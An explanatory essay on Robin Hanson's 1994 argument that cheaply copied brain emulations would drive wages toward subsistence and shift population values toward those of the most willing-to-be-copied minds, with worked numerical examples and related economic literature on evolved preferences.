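# Robin Hanson's argument that competition among copied minds would change human values

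## Uploads, copies and the belief that human motives would survive

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay he wrote as a graduate student, he asked what would happen if people learned to run working models of human brains on computers, which he called uploads, before they learned to program human-level intelligence from scratch. He expected the number of uploads to explode, their wages to fall, and motives that few people have now to become common among them quite soon.

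Copying can change what people in general want, even though each new copy of an upload has exactly the motives of the person it came from. Suppose ten people upload. Nine dislike the idea of duplicates and refuse to be copied, while Alice agrees to a million copies. Nobody's character has changed, but almost the whole population now has Alice's character, and any unusual trait of hers, such as a strong dislike of holidays, has become normal. Hanson's case depends on his reasons for thinking that the most copied people would be unusual in the same way. He expected competition to favour "capable people willing to work for low wages".

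He used "values" to mean "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc.," which includes both how much someone likes a free afternoon and whether she thinks lying is wrong.

### Where the essay came from

Hanson came to economics late. He took degrees in physics and the philosophy of science and then spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. In the essay he counts these as nine years of AI research. (The moderator who introduced a later talk by Hanson spread the nine years over artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing, so the phrase is a little generous.)

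Hanson described how he came to write the essay twelve years later, in a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes published as Hanson and Hughes (2006). He had long taken part in mailing lists and conferences about future technology, and he thought such speculation drew on plenty of physics and biology but little social science, which was part of his reason for studying economics. Over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school, he tried to address this by applying simple economic theory to uploads, which he judged the most important future scenario that anyone could analyse. He dated the essay 8 March 1994. Because it was fairly informal, he did not try an economics journal, and the six-page essay appeared in the magazine *Extropy*, volume 6, number 2.

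The Extropians, who published the magazine, were a loose, largely Californian group of technological optimists who hoped to escape death and travel through space. McClellan (1995) reported in the *Observer* article *The Tomorrow People* that they also wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Max More and T.O. Morrow started the magazine in 1988 with 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, and an e-mail list followed in 1991.

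Many of the discussions behind the essay took place on that list. Hanson was writing for people who already found uploading plausible, so he spends a few paragraphs on whether uploads are possible and most of his space on what would follow. The essay has no equations and hardly any data, so its argument depends on his reasoning from standard economic models and Darwinian biology.

### What an upload is

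Hanson began by guessing that computers might match the raw computing power of a brain well before anyone knew how to program a mind to run on them. In a footnote, he called this his own impression and said that many AI researchers disagreed.

Meanwhile brain science might advance from the bottom up. Researchers could learn how a small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell or a cluster of cells, changes its state in response to its neighbours, and still have little idea how the whole thing is organised. Someone could then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its internal state and its connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the whole should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain. This is an upload. (Later authors mostly say "whole brain emulation", or "em" for short.)

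Hanson compared uploading a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or a new kind of machine. Programmers can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Someone who knows no tax law could port a tax program. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the rules by which small units change state. Building an AI from scratch is more like writing a new tax program, which does require knowing tax law.

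Someone who ports a mind to a computer copies its motives along with everything else, without knowing which part to edit to change them.

In defense of the premise, Hanson argued that a good enough model of the brain's units ought to exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states are stable under small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity might play an important role in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. He conceded that the model might be hard to find. He also expected some early models to get something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, and to go mad or attempt suicide.

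Hanson did not consider a model between the mad one and the perfect one, sane enough to hold down a job but slightly off in temperament. Its copies would share its motives exactly, but those motives would only roughly match the original human's. His argument about populations would still hold, though the belief that uploads are simply people would be harder to defend.

Hanson mostly left consciousness aside. He wrote that some people would doubt that an upload feels anything, but that it would have to act as if it did, since it acts like the original brain. That behaviour is enough for an argument about jobs and wages.

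The first uploads would need only simple bodies. With crude fingers and eyes or ears, they could write novels or do mathematics, and with better robot bodies or virtual reality they could do most other jobs. Hanson thought that some people would volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains, and that investors would pay for the scans because uploads could earn money. The "dawn" in his subtitle, *The crack of a future dawn*, is the day that money begins to flow.

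### Why copying matters more than speed or long life

An upload, a mind running on a computer, could think much faster than a biological brain. Hanson assumed that modeling a brain at ordinary speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build the tiny mechanical computers that the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had described. On those assumptions, an upload could live on about 16 watts in a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall, with a brain fast enough to keep up with body motions some 260 times faster than a person's. Hanson noted that it would glow in air and might prefer to live under water to keep cool. An upload that could afford backups could also live for a very long time, because after an accident someone would load its latest saved brain state into new hardware.

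Fast thought and long life do not add new individuals to the population. An upload that thinks 260 times faster than a person gets through 260 years of thought in a calendar year, but it is still one individual with one set of motives. A backup keeps that individual in existence.

Copying a mind takes no machinery beyond what backups already require. Someone reads out the state of one brain and writes it into a second while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one uploaded person form a copy family, or clan. Hanson guessed that some families would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

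Producing a new lawyer now usually means that two parents spend about two decades raising and schooling a child, then pay for law school, and the child may still choose another profession. Upload copies, Hanson wrote, "do not need to be raised to adulthood and then trained in some profession". A copy of a contract lawyer could practice contract law from its first day, though it would have to learn its way around a new office and would need to study if it wanted to change trades. Making another copy would still require time for a factory to build a brain and body, and someone to pay for them.

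The difference in pace is enormous. Twenty doublings turn one lawyer into slightly more than a million. Human beings who doubled their numbers every generation of twenty-five years would need five centuries for that. If factories could double the number of copies every month, uploads would need less than two years. (The monthly figure is only an illustration; Hanson gave none.)

Even people who knew the subject did not always see that uploads could be copied. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen wrote to Hanson that he had always thought of an upload as the digital continuation of one flesh-and-blood personality, so he did not see how uploads could multiply faster than ordinary humans. In *Re: The Poor Masses*, Hanson (1996) replied with a link to his essay and a single sentence, saying he presumed that uploads are easily copied because they are digital.

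### The expectation that motives would carry over

In the early 1990s, some people who thought about future minds were comforted by the idea that these minds might descend from human ones. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if people could shape this event as they pleased, they should wish for one in which "humans themselves would become their own successors" and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. He seems to have thought that a being who remembers having been human has some reason to be kind to people who are still human.

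The roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) gave more of an argument in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He imagined people who replace body and brain with artificial parts, give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. He expected these "ex-humans" to stay decent even though they could rebuild themselves however they liked, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?" He reasoned that nobody can foresee all the effects of rewriting their own character, so a prudent being would leave its time-tested core alone. He also thought that beings who live indefinitely and can remember billions of acquaintances would value a good reputation.

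Ordinary Extropians took the assumption for granted. McClellan's article opens with a young Extropian called Jay Prime Positive, whom Hanson thanks in his essay, discussing what sort of body he would like after he uploads. He apparently did not question that he would be the one living in it.

Vinge was uneasy despite his hope. He wrote that human beings carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from nothing might turn out "much more benign" than one "based on fang and talon". He too expected human motives to survive, and that was why he feared minds descended from humans. He did see one way those motives might be lost. A mind that lives for thousands of years has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have in the end for the person it had once been. Such change within one mind over time is value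 drift, which differs from a change in which minds make up the population.

Hanson partly shared the expectation that human motives would survive. He wrote that people of the period would be "basically the same sort of people with the same sort of motivations". He was describing humans who have wrapped their brains in computer aids, shortly before introducing uploads, but his reason, that nobody would understand the brain well enough to redesign it, also applies to uploads. He pointed out that evolution, too, had mostly left the old parts of the brain alone and wrapped new ones around them. He expected people to eventually learn enough to merge copies or split off parts of minds. The upload era would then be over, and many of his forecasts might no longer apply.

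Hanson did not accept that a population would keep its motives just because each mind in it did. Moravec's argument about decency concerns what one being would do with its own character, and it may well be right about that, but it has no bearing on how many minds of each character there will be. Moravec did write that Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter" and that the basic principles of his ex-humans would slowly evolve. But he had in mind selection among minds that keep altering themselves over a very long future. Hanson's argument needs no alterations to get started, only unequal numbers of copies. Vinge and Moravec both commented on drafts of Hanson's essay, so he presumably understood the views he was disputing.

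### Three terms

The rest of the argument uses some vocabulary from economics and biology.

A *subsistence wage* is the lowest income on which a worker can survive and stay productive. A courier on this wage earns just enough for food, a room and repairs to his bicycle. If his pay drops, he skips the repairs, makes fewer deliveries and earns even less. Instead of food and rent, an upload would mainly need hardware and energy, which could be very cheap. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson used one dollar a year as an illustrative figure for the hardware.

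A *Malthusian economy*, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, is one in which population grows as fast as output allows, so income per head stays near subsistence. If visitors to a town pond bring twice as much bread, there will soon be twice as many ducks, each about as hungry as before. According to Hanson (1999), in *Re: Uploaded memories*, people lived like this for most of history, because for many millennia the economy took about 900 years to double and population could double much faster. A well-fed population that doubled every thirty years would grow a billionfold in 900 years, while output merely doubled. No population did so, because it ran short of food first. In the last few centuries output has grown faster than population, and incomes have risen. Hanson predicted that uploads would bring Malthusian conditions back, because the number of copies could grow faster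 than even an economy that doubled every year.

*Selection of values* is the spread of some values because the people who hold them leave more descendants or copies, or control more wealth. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, a religious community in North America who, he noted, had averaged nine children per family for a century. A thousand people with families of that size would become 1.8 million after five generations if every child followed its parents' custom. They would then outnumber a neighbouring population of a million that had two children per couple, even though nobody in either group had changed their mind about family size.

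In practice, some of the children leave, and others choose to have only two children of their own. Five generations also take well over a century, and much else changes in that time. Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for this sort of selection to keep up among ordinary humans. Uploads would remove both obstacles, since a copy starts with exactly its original's values and is ready as soon as the hardware is. He wrote that the main remaining limits on reproduction would be economic and political, namely who would want to pay for copies and who would try to stop them.

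## How copying would drive wages towards subsistence

People would pay for copies of an upload mainly because copies can earn wages. But each new copy would compete for work with everyone already in the trade, so wages would fall as investors paid for more copies. Hanson forecasts low wages because he expects copying to continue until nobody has a reason to make another copy.

Hanson's conclusion that wages would fall towards subsistence depends on four premises. First, uploading is easier than writing human-level AI. Second, human labour is worth paying for when uploads arrive. Third, copying is cheap, and governments permit it or fail to prevent it. Fourth, a few capable uploads are willing to have copies made who will work for low pay.

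### What has to be true first

If a program could draft contracts as well as a lawyer and cost less to run, no investor would pay to scan a lawyer. Contract law is Hanson's main example of an upload's trade, and he guessed in a footnote that the hardware of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that has little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". But he thought the software might take much longer. Losing a few trades to AI would weaken his argument only slightly, since uploads would compete for the remaining ones. If AI became cheap in every trade, wages might well collapse anyway, but without a population of copied people.

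When Hanson said that human labour stays productive, he meant that working substantially less would substantially reduce the value of what people produce, however many machines they use. He contrasted this with a world of loyal human-level AIs, where there would be hardly any point in working. He compared having such AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself.

He sketched a small model of this in a footnote, in which a person's satisfaction is a product of powers of leisure and consumption. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two powers are equal. Let *w* be what she would earn if she worked all the time, and *N* her income from other sources. The share of her time that she should take as leisure is then

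leisure share = ½ (1 + *N*/*w*), up to a maximum of 1.

With no other income, she takes half her time off whether her wage is low or high, which fits the fact that people went on working as they grew much richer. She stops working once her other income *N* is as large as her wage *w*. A single slave as skilled as her would earn her that much, ignoring the cost of keeping the slave. Hanson therefore expected people to go on working until machines could replace them completely, even if the median worker was fabulously rich by present standards. Labour is also a large part of the economy. He noted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

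In the same article he gave rough estimates of the cost of copying. The first machine to run a human mind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it only millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. These figures are guesses, but they fit the argument, which requires later copies to cost much less than the first. Copying must also be fast enough for the number of copies to grow faster than their total wealth. According to Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), only the rate at which factories make the hardware would limit the speed of copying.

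The legal half of this premise is less secure. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson called falling wages "a very robust prediction" that only very draconian global intervention could stop. He also said that he was using the economist's usual reference point, supply and demand with few regulations, and was not claiming there would be no regulation. So the prediction is robust if one starts from light regulation and believes that ordinary enforcement would fail. Hanson expected it to fail, writing in his 2008 article that the wealth on offer would create a sprawling black market wherever governments tried to restrict copying without enormous force.

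### The contract lawyer

Hanson argued for the premise about willingness to be copied with an example. An upload who practises contract law has no particular feelings about whether there should be more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep everything that only one of them can have, such as her job, her spouse and a painting she owns, and the copy would start from scratch.

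She might reasonably agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, meaning better than never having existed. The copy could practise contract law too, so she has to judge whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

The copy can even start in debt. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can buy the copy's brain and body and collect payments from its wages, and the copy may still have enough left to be glad it exists. Nobody has to be rich or generous for this to happen, because a copy with no assets can pay for its own creation, much as a student with no money can borrow to pay for law school. Hanson added that the lender might be the original herself, and that the deal might be closer to a joint investment, in which the lender bears some of the risk that the copy earns less than expected.

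This depends on lenders getting their money back. Hanson suggested that they might refuse to lend to any upload whose copy family included a deliberate defaulter, or might lend to a family as a whole. He pointed out that the law would have to allow such arrangements. Otherwise, copying would be limited mostly to uploads and backers who could pay up front and bear the loss. His "low-regulation" world therefore includes some fairly strict contract law.

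Hanson then dropped the assumption that the lawyer has no feelings about copies. She might like the company, but she would presumably dislike the extra competition for her job. After weighing all this, she would have some lowest expected income at which she would agree to a copy. Hanson accepted that some uploads, "perhaps even most", would reject this reasoning. He thought their refusal would do nothing to keep wages up, because the uploads who accepted it would keep copying.

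### When to stop copying

Hanson set out the lawyer's rule in words. It comes to this: she agrees to another copy as long as

*w* − *h* − *d* > *m*.

Here *w* is the yearly wage the copy can expect, *h* is the yearly cost of its hardware and energy, *d* is the yearly payment on its loan, and *m* is the lowest income, after those costs, at which she thinks the copy is worth making.

Suppose three uploaded lawyers do equally good work. (The numbers here are illustrative; Hanson gave none.) Each copy costs 10 a year in hardware and loan payments. Ann will make a copy only if it would have at least 60 a year left after those costs. Ben wants 30, and Cleo wants 5. Contract lawyers initially earn 100 a year, so all three are willing to make copies.

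As the copies look for work, the wage drops. When it reaches 70, another copy of Ann would have exactly 60 left, so she stops copying herself. Ben and Cleo continue until the wage reaches 40, when Ben stops too. If Cleo's copies keep copying themselves, the wage falls to 15.

| Wage | Left after costs of 10 | Who still agrees to copies |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | More than 60 | Ann, Ben and Cleo |
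| Between 40 and 70 | 30 to 60 | Ben and Cleo |
| Between 15 and 40 | 5 to 30 | Cleo |
| 15 | 5 | Nobody |

Copies of Ann and Ben now earn far less than they thought acceptable when they agreed to exist. Some will move to better-paid trades, some will live on savings, and others may stop running. There are many more contract lawyers than before, and nearly all are copies of Cleo.

The average of the three minimums, about 32, has no effect on the final wage, and adding a thousand more lawyers like Ann would not raise it. In an ordinary labour market Cleo could do only one person's work, so her willingness to work for 15 would hardly affect anyone else's pay. Copying removes that limit, so Hanson needed only "a few such uploads".

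Hanson specified in a footnote that by the lowest wage he meant the lowest per unit of product, not per hour. Suppose a copy of Cleo costs clients 15 a year and drafts 100 contracts, so each contract costs 0.15. A fourth lawyer, Dee, needs 24 a year but drafts 200 contracts, so hers cost 0.12 each. Clients would hire Dee's copies instead of Cleo's, even though Dee's live better. Hanson's forecast is therefore that work will go to the uploads who do it most cheaply, who need not be the poorest, so a very able upload can ask for somewhat more and still be hired.

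A lack of trained uploads would do little to protect wages in a trade. If plumbers earn 40 and paying off the training adds 5 a year to the costs of a copy of Cleo, she will send copies into plumbing until plumbers earn 20. Hanson thought this would happen even if scanning were very expensive or volunteers very rare, though more slowly. Once one copy is trained, all the others can be copied from it. Hanson told Gizmodo that training a single emulation could produce a billion competent lawyers.

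### Where the fall ends

Cleo stopped at 15 because she did not think copies were worth making for less. Hanson called this a values limit. The population of uploads reaches it when almost no capable and versatile upload still wants copies at the going wage, even though workers could survive on less.

A subsistence limit is different because it doesn't depend on how willing people are to be copied. Suppose a copy needs to spend 3 a year, on top of its costs of 10, on rest, company and a tolerable place to live to do good work. If it spends only 2, it gets tired and careless and does a fifth less work. At a wage of 13 for full work, it would then earn 10.4, which doesn't cover even its reduced spending of 12. So the wage cannot stay below 13. Cleo's 15 is two above this floor, and someone with a minimum of 3 would bring the wage down to it.

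Hanson argued that if people's typical values stayed as they are, those values would limit how far wages fell, because few of today's people who would make productive uploads would agree to work for subsistence wages. He expected wages to keep falling because the population would come to consist of the few who would agree.

Neither limit is necessarily miserable in absolute terms. The floor depends on what it costs to run an upload and keep it productive, and a comfortable virtual house might cost almost nothing. An upload at subsistence has little left over after paying for what it needs to stay productive, but how pleasant its life is depends on what that money buys.

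### Why total wealth would rise

An economy can produce far more in total while each worker earns less. Suppose a country's output is proportional to *L*^(2/3), where *L* is the number of workers, and nothing else changes. (The exponent equals the share of income that goes to wages.) The country starts with a million workers who each earn 60, and owners of land, factories and other capital receive 30 million in total.

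Adding seven million copies makes the workforce eight times as large. Since 8^(2/3) = 4, output is four times as large, and the wage halves.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 8 million |
| Wage | 60 | 30 |
| Total wages | 60 million | 240 million |
| Income of owners | 30 million | 120 million |
| Total output | 90 million | 360 million |

Running the seven million copies at 10 each uses 70 million of the extra 270 million, leaving the country 200 million better off. Output per worker has fallen from 90 to 45.

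The effect on the original million people depends on what they own. If they own equal shares of the capital, each person's income rises from 90 to 150, even before any profit on loans to copies. The income of someone who owns nothing and lives on wages falls from 60 to 30. If copying went on until the wage reached 15, there would be 64 million workers and sixteen times the original output, and the income gap between someone with an equal share and someone with only wages would be much wider.

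Hanson also argued that total wealth would rise, by which he meant the market value of all capital, including the earning power of uploads as well as buildings and company shares. He argued that most ordinary people would gain if their assets roughly matched this overall mix and if enough of the uploads' wages went to repay loans from firms in which those people owned shares. He thought such a person "could stop working, yet get richer and richer". Many people now have most of their wealth in their own ability to work, so he advised readers to diversify and to look for ways of selling part of their future wages. He also noted that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the result, in which case his fallback was to tax copies.

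Hanson did not think the uploads had much to complain about, because an upload who makes many copies has shown that she prefers many poorer copies to one rich one, as parents accept the expense of children. This seems fair for Cleo but is less convincing for Ann's copies, who were made when the wage was above 70 and then saw it fall to 15. A careful upload would consider future wages before agreeing, but she might guess wrong, and her copies would still owe the money.

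The table leaves out growth in capital, but in practice the country would build more offices and machines. In his 2012 talk, Hanson observed that a person with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than a person with 500, so an economy that can make machines quickly but people slowly soon gains less and less from each new machine. If factories can make the workers too, this limit on growth disappears. Hanson's formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also produced much faster growth in output together with rapidly falling consumption per mind.

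### Could growth keep wages up?

More capital and better technology make each worker more productive, and they might do so fast enough to offset the extra workers. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, examines this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human job. It uses a standard formula in which more workers lower the wage, while more capital and better technology raise it. If workers and capital both double and nothing else is scarce, the wage stays the same. The wage falls if workers multiply faster than capital. According to the article, there is reason to expect this at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. The wage also falls if something in fixed supply, such as land, becomes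 the bottleneck. But faster invention could keep wages up for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution.

For uploads, these offsetting forces are weaker than they look because the number of copies responds to the wage. Suppose new machinery raises a lawyer's wage from 15 to 20. Under her rule, Cleo then makes more copies until the wage falls back to 15. Capital growth can keep the wage above that level only while capital grows faster than factories can make new brains. The higher wage might last for years, but it isn't an equilibrium.

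*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can eventually do every job and computing power grows without limit, and finds that average human wages still end up higher than before AGI. In this model, a worker can earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Hanson's argument implies much the same ceiling, since an employer will not pay a lawyer more than a copy would charge. The two differ mainly over the price of computing, which Hanson expected to become very low, whereas in Restrepo's model each unit of computing power stays valuable however much of it there is.

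Suppose the hardware to run a lawyer's mind rents for 100,000 dollars a year. A human lawyer could charge about that much and live well, while an upload who charged the same would spend all of it on hardware and live at subsistence. Human wages would fall below what a human can live on only if the hardware were also cheap, which is a separate forecast about computer prices.

### What would only slow the fall

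Hanson gave several reasons why wages would not fall immediately. Jobs differ, and people take time to learn each new one. A fast upload might read the textbooks in an afternoon, but most learning on the job comes from watching and working with colleagues. At first those colleagues would mostly be ordinary humans managing equipment built for human speeds. An upload that thinks 260 times faster than the person training it would spend most of its time waiting. Hanson thought early employers might not find the extra speed worth the cost of the hardware. As uploads made up more of the workforce, whole communities of them could settle on a faster speed.

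Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. That delay would last only until someone built a robot body that was good enough and cheap enough.

High interest rates could also slow the fall in wages. Hanson thought that if fast uploads could increase their wealth as quickly as they think, market interest rates would rise to match. Interest on a brain and body that cost 100 would be 5 a year at a rate of 5 per cent, but 50 a year at 50 per cent. At the higher rate, a copy of Cleo could no longer live on 15, so copying would pause at a higher wage until hardware became cheaper.

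Uploads might also wear out. Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, an upload might go mad in some unknown way or lose its ability to learn. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he later argued that minds become less flexible as they gain experience, until an old one can no longer earn enough to support itself. But an employer can replace a worn-out lawyer with a new copy from a backup that the family saved when she was younger. Ageing therefore raises the cost of training, because the family must invest in backups below some critical age, but it does not make lawyers scarce.

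### What could stop it

A client who wants a contract may be glad to hire one of a million identical lawyers. Hanson thought standardised workers would have a particular advantage in building a reputation, since a client who has hired one copy knows what to expect from the next. He was less sure about trades that reward creativity, where a large family of copies might suffer from thinking too much alike. If readers want novels by Ann as well as novels by Cleo, and Cleo cannot imitate Ann, then Ann's copies can hold out for 70. Wages stop falling wherever customers insist on a particular kind of mind and people of that kind refuse to work for low pay. Hanson did not say how many trades are like this.

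A family might also limit its own numbers. Hanson compared trained uploads with software, which is expensive to write and almost free to copy, but sells for much more than the cost of a copy. If a family spent a million training its first patent lawyer, recovering that money would add only 0.1 to the yearly price of a lawyer if a million copies each worked for ten years, but 1,000 if only a hundred did. To charge such prices, some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, instead of letting individual copies make more whenever they liked. Hanson thought informal understandings might be enough in other families.

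Prices in small and specialised trades could therefore stay far above the cost of hardware. This needn't make the workers rich, because the extra money goes to whoever paid for the training. A patent lawyer who brings in 1,015 a year and owes 1,000 of it to her family is no better off than Cleo. Competition also limits the margin, since a rival family can train its own patent lawyers if they earn more than the training costs.

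A family of copies with no rivals can keep the price up for as long as it likes, which is a problem for the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo. Once the wage has fallen to 40, Ben no longer wants copies, and Cleo has no rivals. If each of her copies decides alone whether to make another, the wage still falls to 15, because one more lawyer among millions makes almost no difference to the pay of the copy who creates her. But if the family decides together, it can stop at just under 40 and keep the difference. A second lawyer with a minimum of 6 would prevent this, unless the two families came to an agreement. Hanson explained in a footnote that by a few willing uploads he meant enough of them that "they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high", but he didn't say how many that would be.

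Such an agreement would be hard to keep. At a wage of 40, a new copy of Cleo earns 25 a year more than she needs, and an investor who secretly paid for the copy could take most of that surplus. The families would have to watch their lenders as well as one another, and guard against theft. Hanson feared that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves in secret. Slaves have no say over the wage, so piracy would undercut the families' price even if no upload was willing to work for less.

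Hanson thought that "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if the first uploads ran very fast and built up a long lead in experience. He raised this as a problem of inequality, but it also bears on his footnote about conspiracy, because a few dozen families of copies that newcomers could not undercut would have a much better chance of agreeing on a price than thousands would.

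## How competition among copies would change values

As wages fall, only people who would accept the lower pay keep making copies, so their values become more common. To predict where this would lead after many rounds of copying, Hanson borrowed a theory that two economists had developed about the tastes of ordinary humans.

### The theory Hanson borrowed

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, treated people's preferences as a product of natural selection, whereas economists usually take them as given. They used a golden-age model, in which population, capital and output all grow at the same steady rate, and let population size depend on how people choose to live. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that produce the most descendants from the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

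An example with invented numbers shows why these two results go together. A farming valley has 80,000 acres, and families who like their comforts need 10 acres each to raise two children who survive. Their numbers level off at 8,000 families. Then a few families with plainer tastes arrive, who need only 8 acres. On 10 acres they raise more than two children, so they multiply until the valley holds 10,000 families with 8 acres each. The families who need 10 acres can no longer replace themselves and gradually disappear. Cleo's low minimum set the wage for contract lawyers in much the same way.

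Similar reasoning applies to saving, because a family that saves too little leaves its children poor and one that saves too much goes hungry. Hansson and Stuart found that natural selection favours families that follow the "golden rule", the rate of saving that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). These families care about the well-being of each later generation as much as their own. They still discount future goods a little, because more descendants will share them. If a family grows by 1 per cent a year, saved grain must feed 1 per cent more people a year later, so it is worth saving only if it grows at least that fast.

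The selected preferences also depend on the environment, and a taste for hard work spreads where hard work gives people an advantage. Collins says that Hansson and Stuart expected people in harsh places to like working and saving, to have few neighbours, and to have a lot of capital each.

Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) point out in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* that people in this model live for a single period, so the model cannot distinguish the young from the old. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994) added ages and sexual reproduction. He assumed that human impatience is in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed it could spread. People should then be indifferent between two options that would contribute equally to later generations.

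Consider a mother who can use some food now or save it for her daughter, who will reach the same age one generation later. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so a benefit to her counts half as much. Saving breaks even only if the food doubles in the meantime. In symbols, the yearly return she should demand is

*i* = ln(1/*r*) / *T* + *g*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the person who benefits, *T* is the length of a generation in years and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the population. With *r* = ½, *T* = 28.9 and hardly any population growth, which Rogers took to be the normal state of prehistory, the return comes to about 2.4 per cent a year. He considered this reasonably close to real long-term interest rates. He also found that young adults should be much less patient than children or older people. A woman of 20 who expects some benefit to her survival at 40 should count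 it at only about half its value.

For an exact copy, *r* = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the whole discount for sexual reproduction disappears and only population growth is left. An upload who leaves money to a copy gives up nothing through dilution, and over time the lineages that save on those terms should own more than the others. Hanson's 1994 essay cited Hansson and Stuart in the text and only listed Rogers among the references, but Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, spelled out the conclusion. He forecast "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", Bayesians being people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. (He credited Hansson and Stuart with the findings on sex and age, which are in Rogers.)

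The lineages that competition selects would be patient only relative to how fast the upload population grows. If that population doubled every year, a selected lineage would still turn down an investment that took two years to double.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, supported Rogers's biological approach but argued that his interest rate does not follow. If a mother of 20 and a mother of 30 each save for a newborn daughter until she reaches the mother's current age, one saves for 20 years and the other for 30, and no single interest rate makes both break even. They also objected that Rogers valued all children alike, although a child who inherits more has better prospects. People also seem far more impatient than such models predict. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives a discount rate of 10 per cent a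 year or more, against a couple of per cent in theory. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, showed that evolved discount rates rise when a whole population faces the same uncertain risk of death, which may explain part of the gap.

None of this weakens Hanson's argument much, because it depends only on the general claim that inherited preferences drift towards whatever leaves the most descendants. But it is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of what uploads would want, since economists can study humans directly and still disagree about their preferences. According to the publisher's description of *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson 2026), a great many experiments have produced no consensus on the subject.

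### Why selection is slow among humans and fast among copies

Hanson wrote that, on this Darwinian view, people like comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors to multiply. Europe's shrinking populations reflect a temporary mismatch between old tastes and new surroundings, and given enough generations, groups like the Hutterites should take over. Collins (2011), in *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth*, describes a simulation that adds people who care more about having many children to a modern growing economy. Those people could multiply until the economy was Malthusian again.

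Hanson did not expect this to happen soon. He thought that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would overtake the fastest rate at which ordinary humans can have babies. Income per person would then have to rise, at least until someone built artificial wombs or until raw materials or new knowledge began to run out.

An illustrative calculation shows how much copying changes the timing. Suppose one upload in a million has values that let her kind leave 10 per cent more copies than everyone else in each round of copying. Her kind starts with odds of about one to a million, and every round multiplies the odds by 1.1. It reaches parity after *n* rounds, where

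1.1^*n* = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145.

| Rounds of copying | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50 | about 1 in 8,500 |
| 100 | about 1 in 74 |
| 145 | 1 in 2 |
| 194 | 99 in 100 |

145 rounds take less than three years at one round a week, but about 3,600 years at one round per 25-year human generation. Over that longer period, the values would have had to stay advantageous through every change since the Bronze Age.

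Factories may not be able to keep up with a round a week. At one round a year, the takeover would take 145 years, still 25 times faster than among humans. The type's initial rarity makes little difference. If it started at one in a billion, it would need only about 72 more rounds. The size of its advantage matters much more. With an advantage of 1 per cent, reaching parity would take nearly 1,400 rounds, or about 27 years at one round a week.

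The calculation also assumes that every descendant keeps the type's values, but some Hutterite children leave. If a tenth of each new generation left and nobody joined from outside, the odds would be multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each generation, and the type would slowly die out despite its larger families. Exact copying prevents this loss, so Hanson's argument relies on accurate inheritance at least as much as on speed.

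### Sorting, investors and drift

Hanson did not distinguish between several ways the values of uploads could change. One is sorting, as with Alice and her million copies, where only the number of uploads holding each set of values changes. He expected that the dominant values would soon be those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values".

Investors could shorten the process. In the calculation above, the one-in-a-million type had to prove itself through 145 rounds of competition because nobody could identify it in advance. A lender who could interview a million volunteers and find the one person of that type might fund nobody else, and her type would then dominate from the start. Hanson thought lenders would look for capable people with extreme and "pliable" values because they were the most likely to repay. But lenders can judge candidates only by what they say and do beforehand,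 so someone who is merely good at seeming diligent would also get loans, at least until her copies fell behind on the payments.

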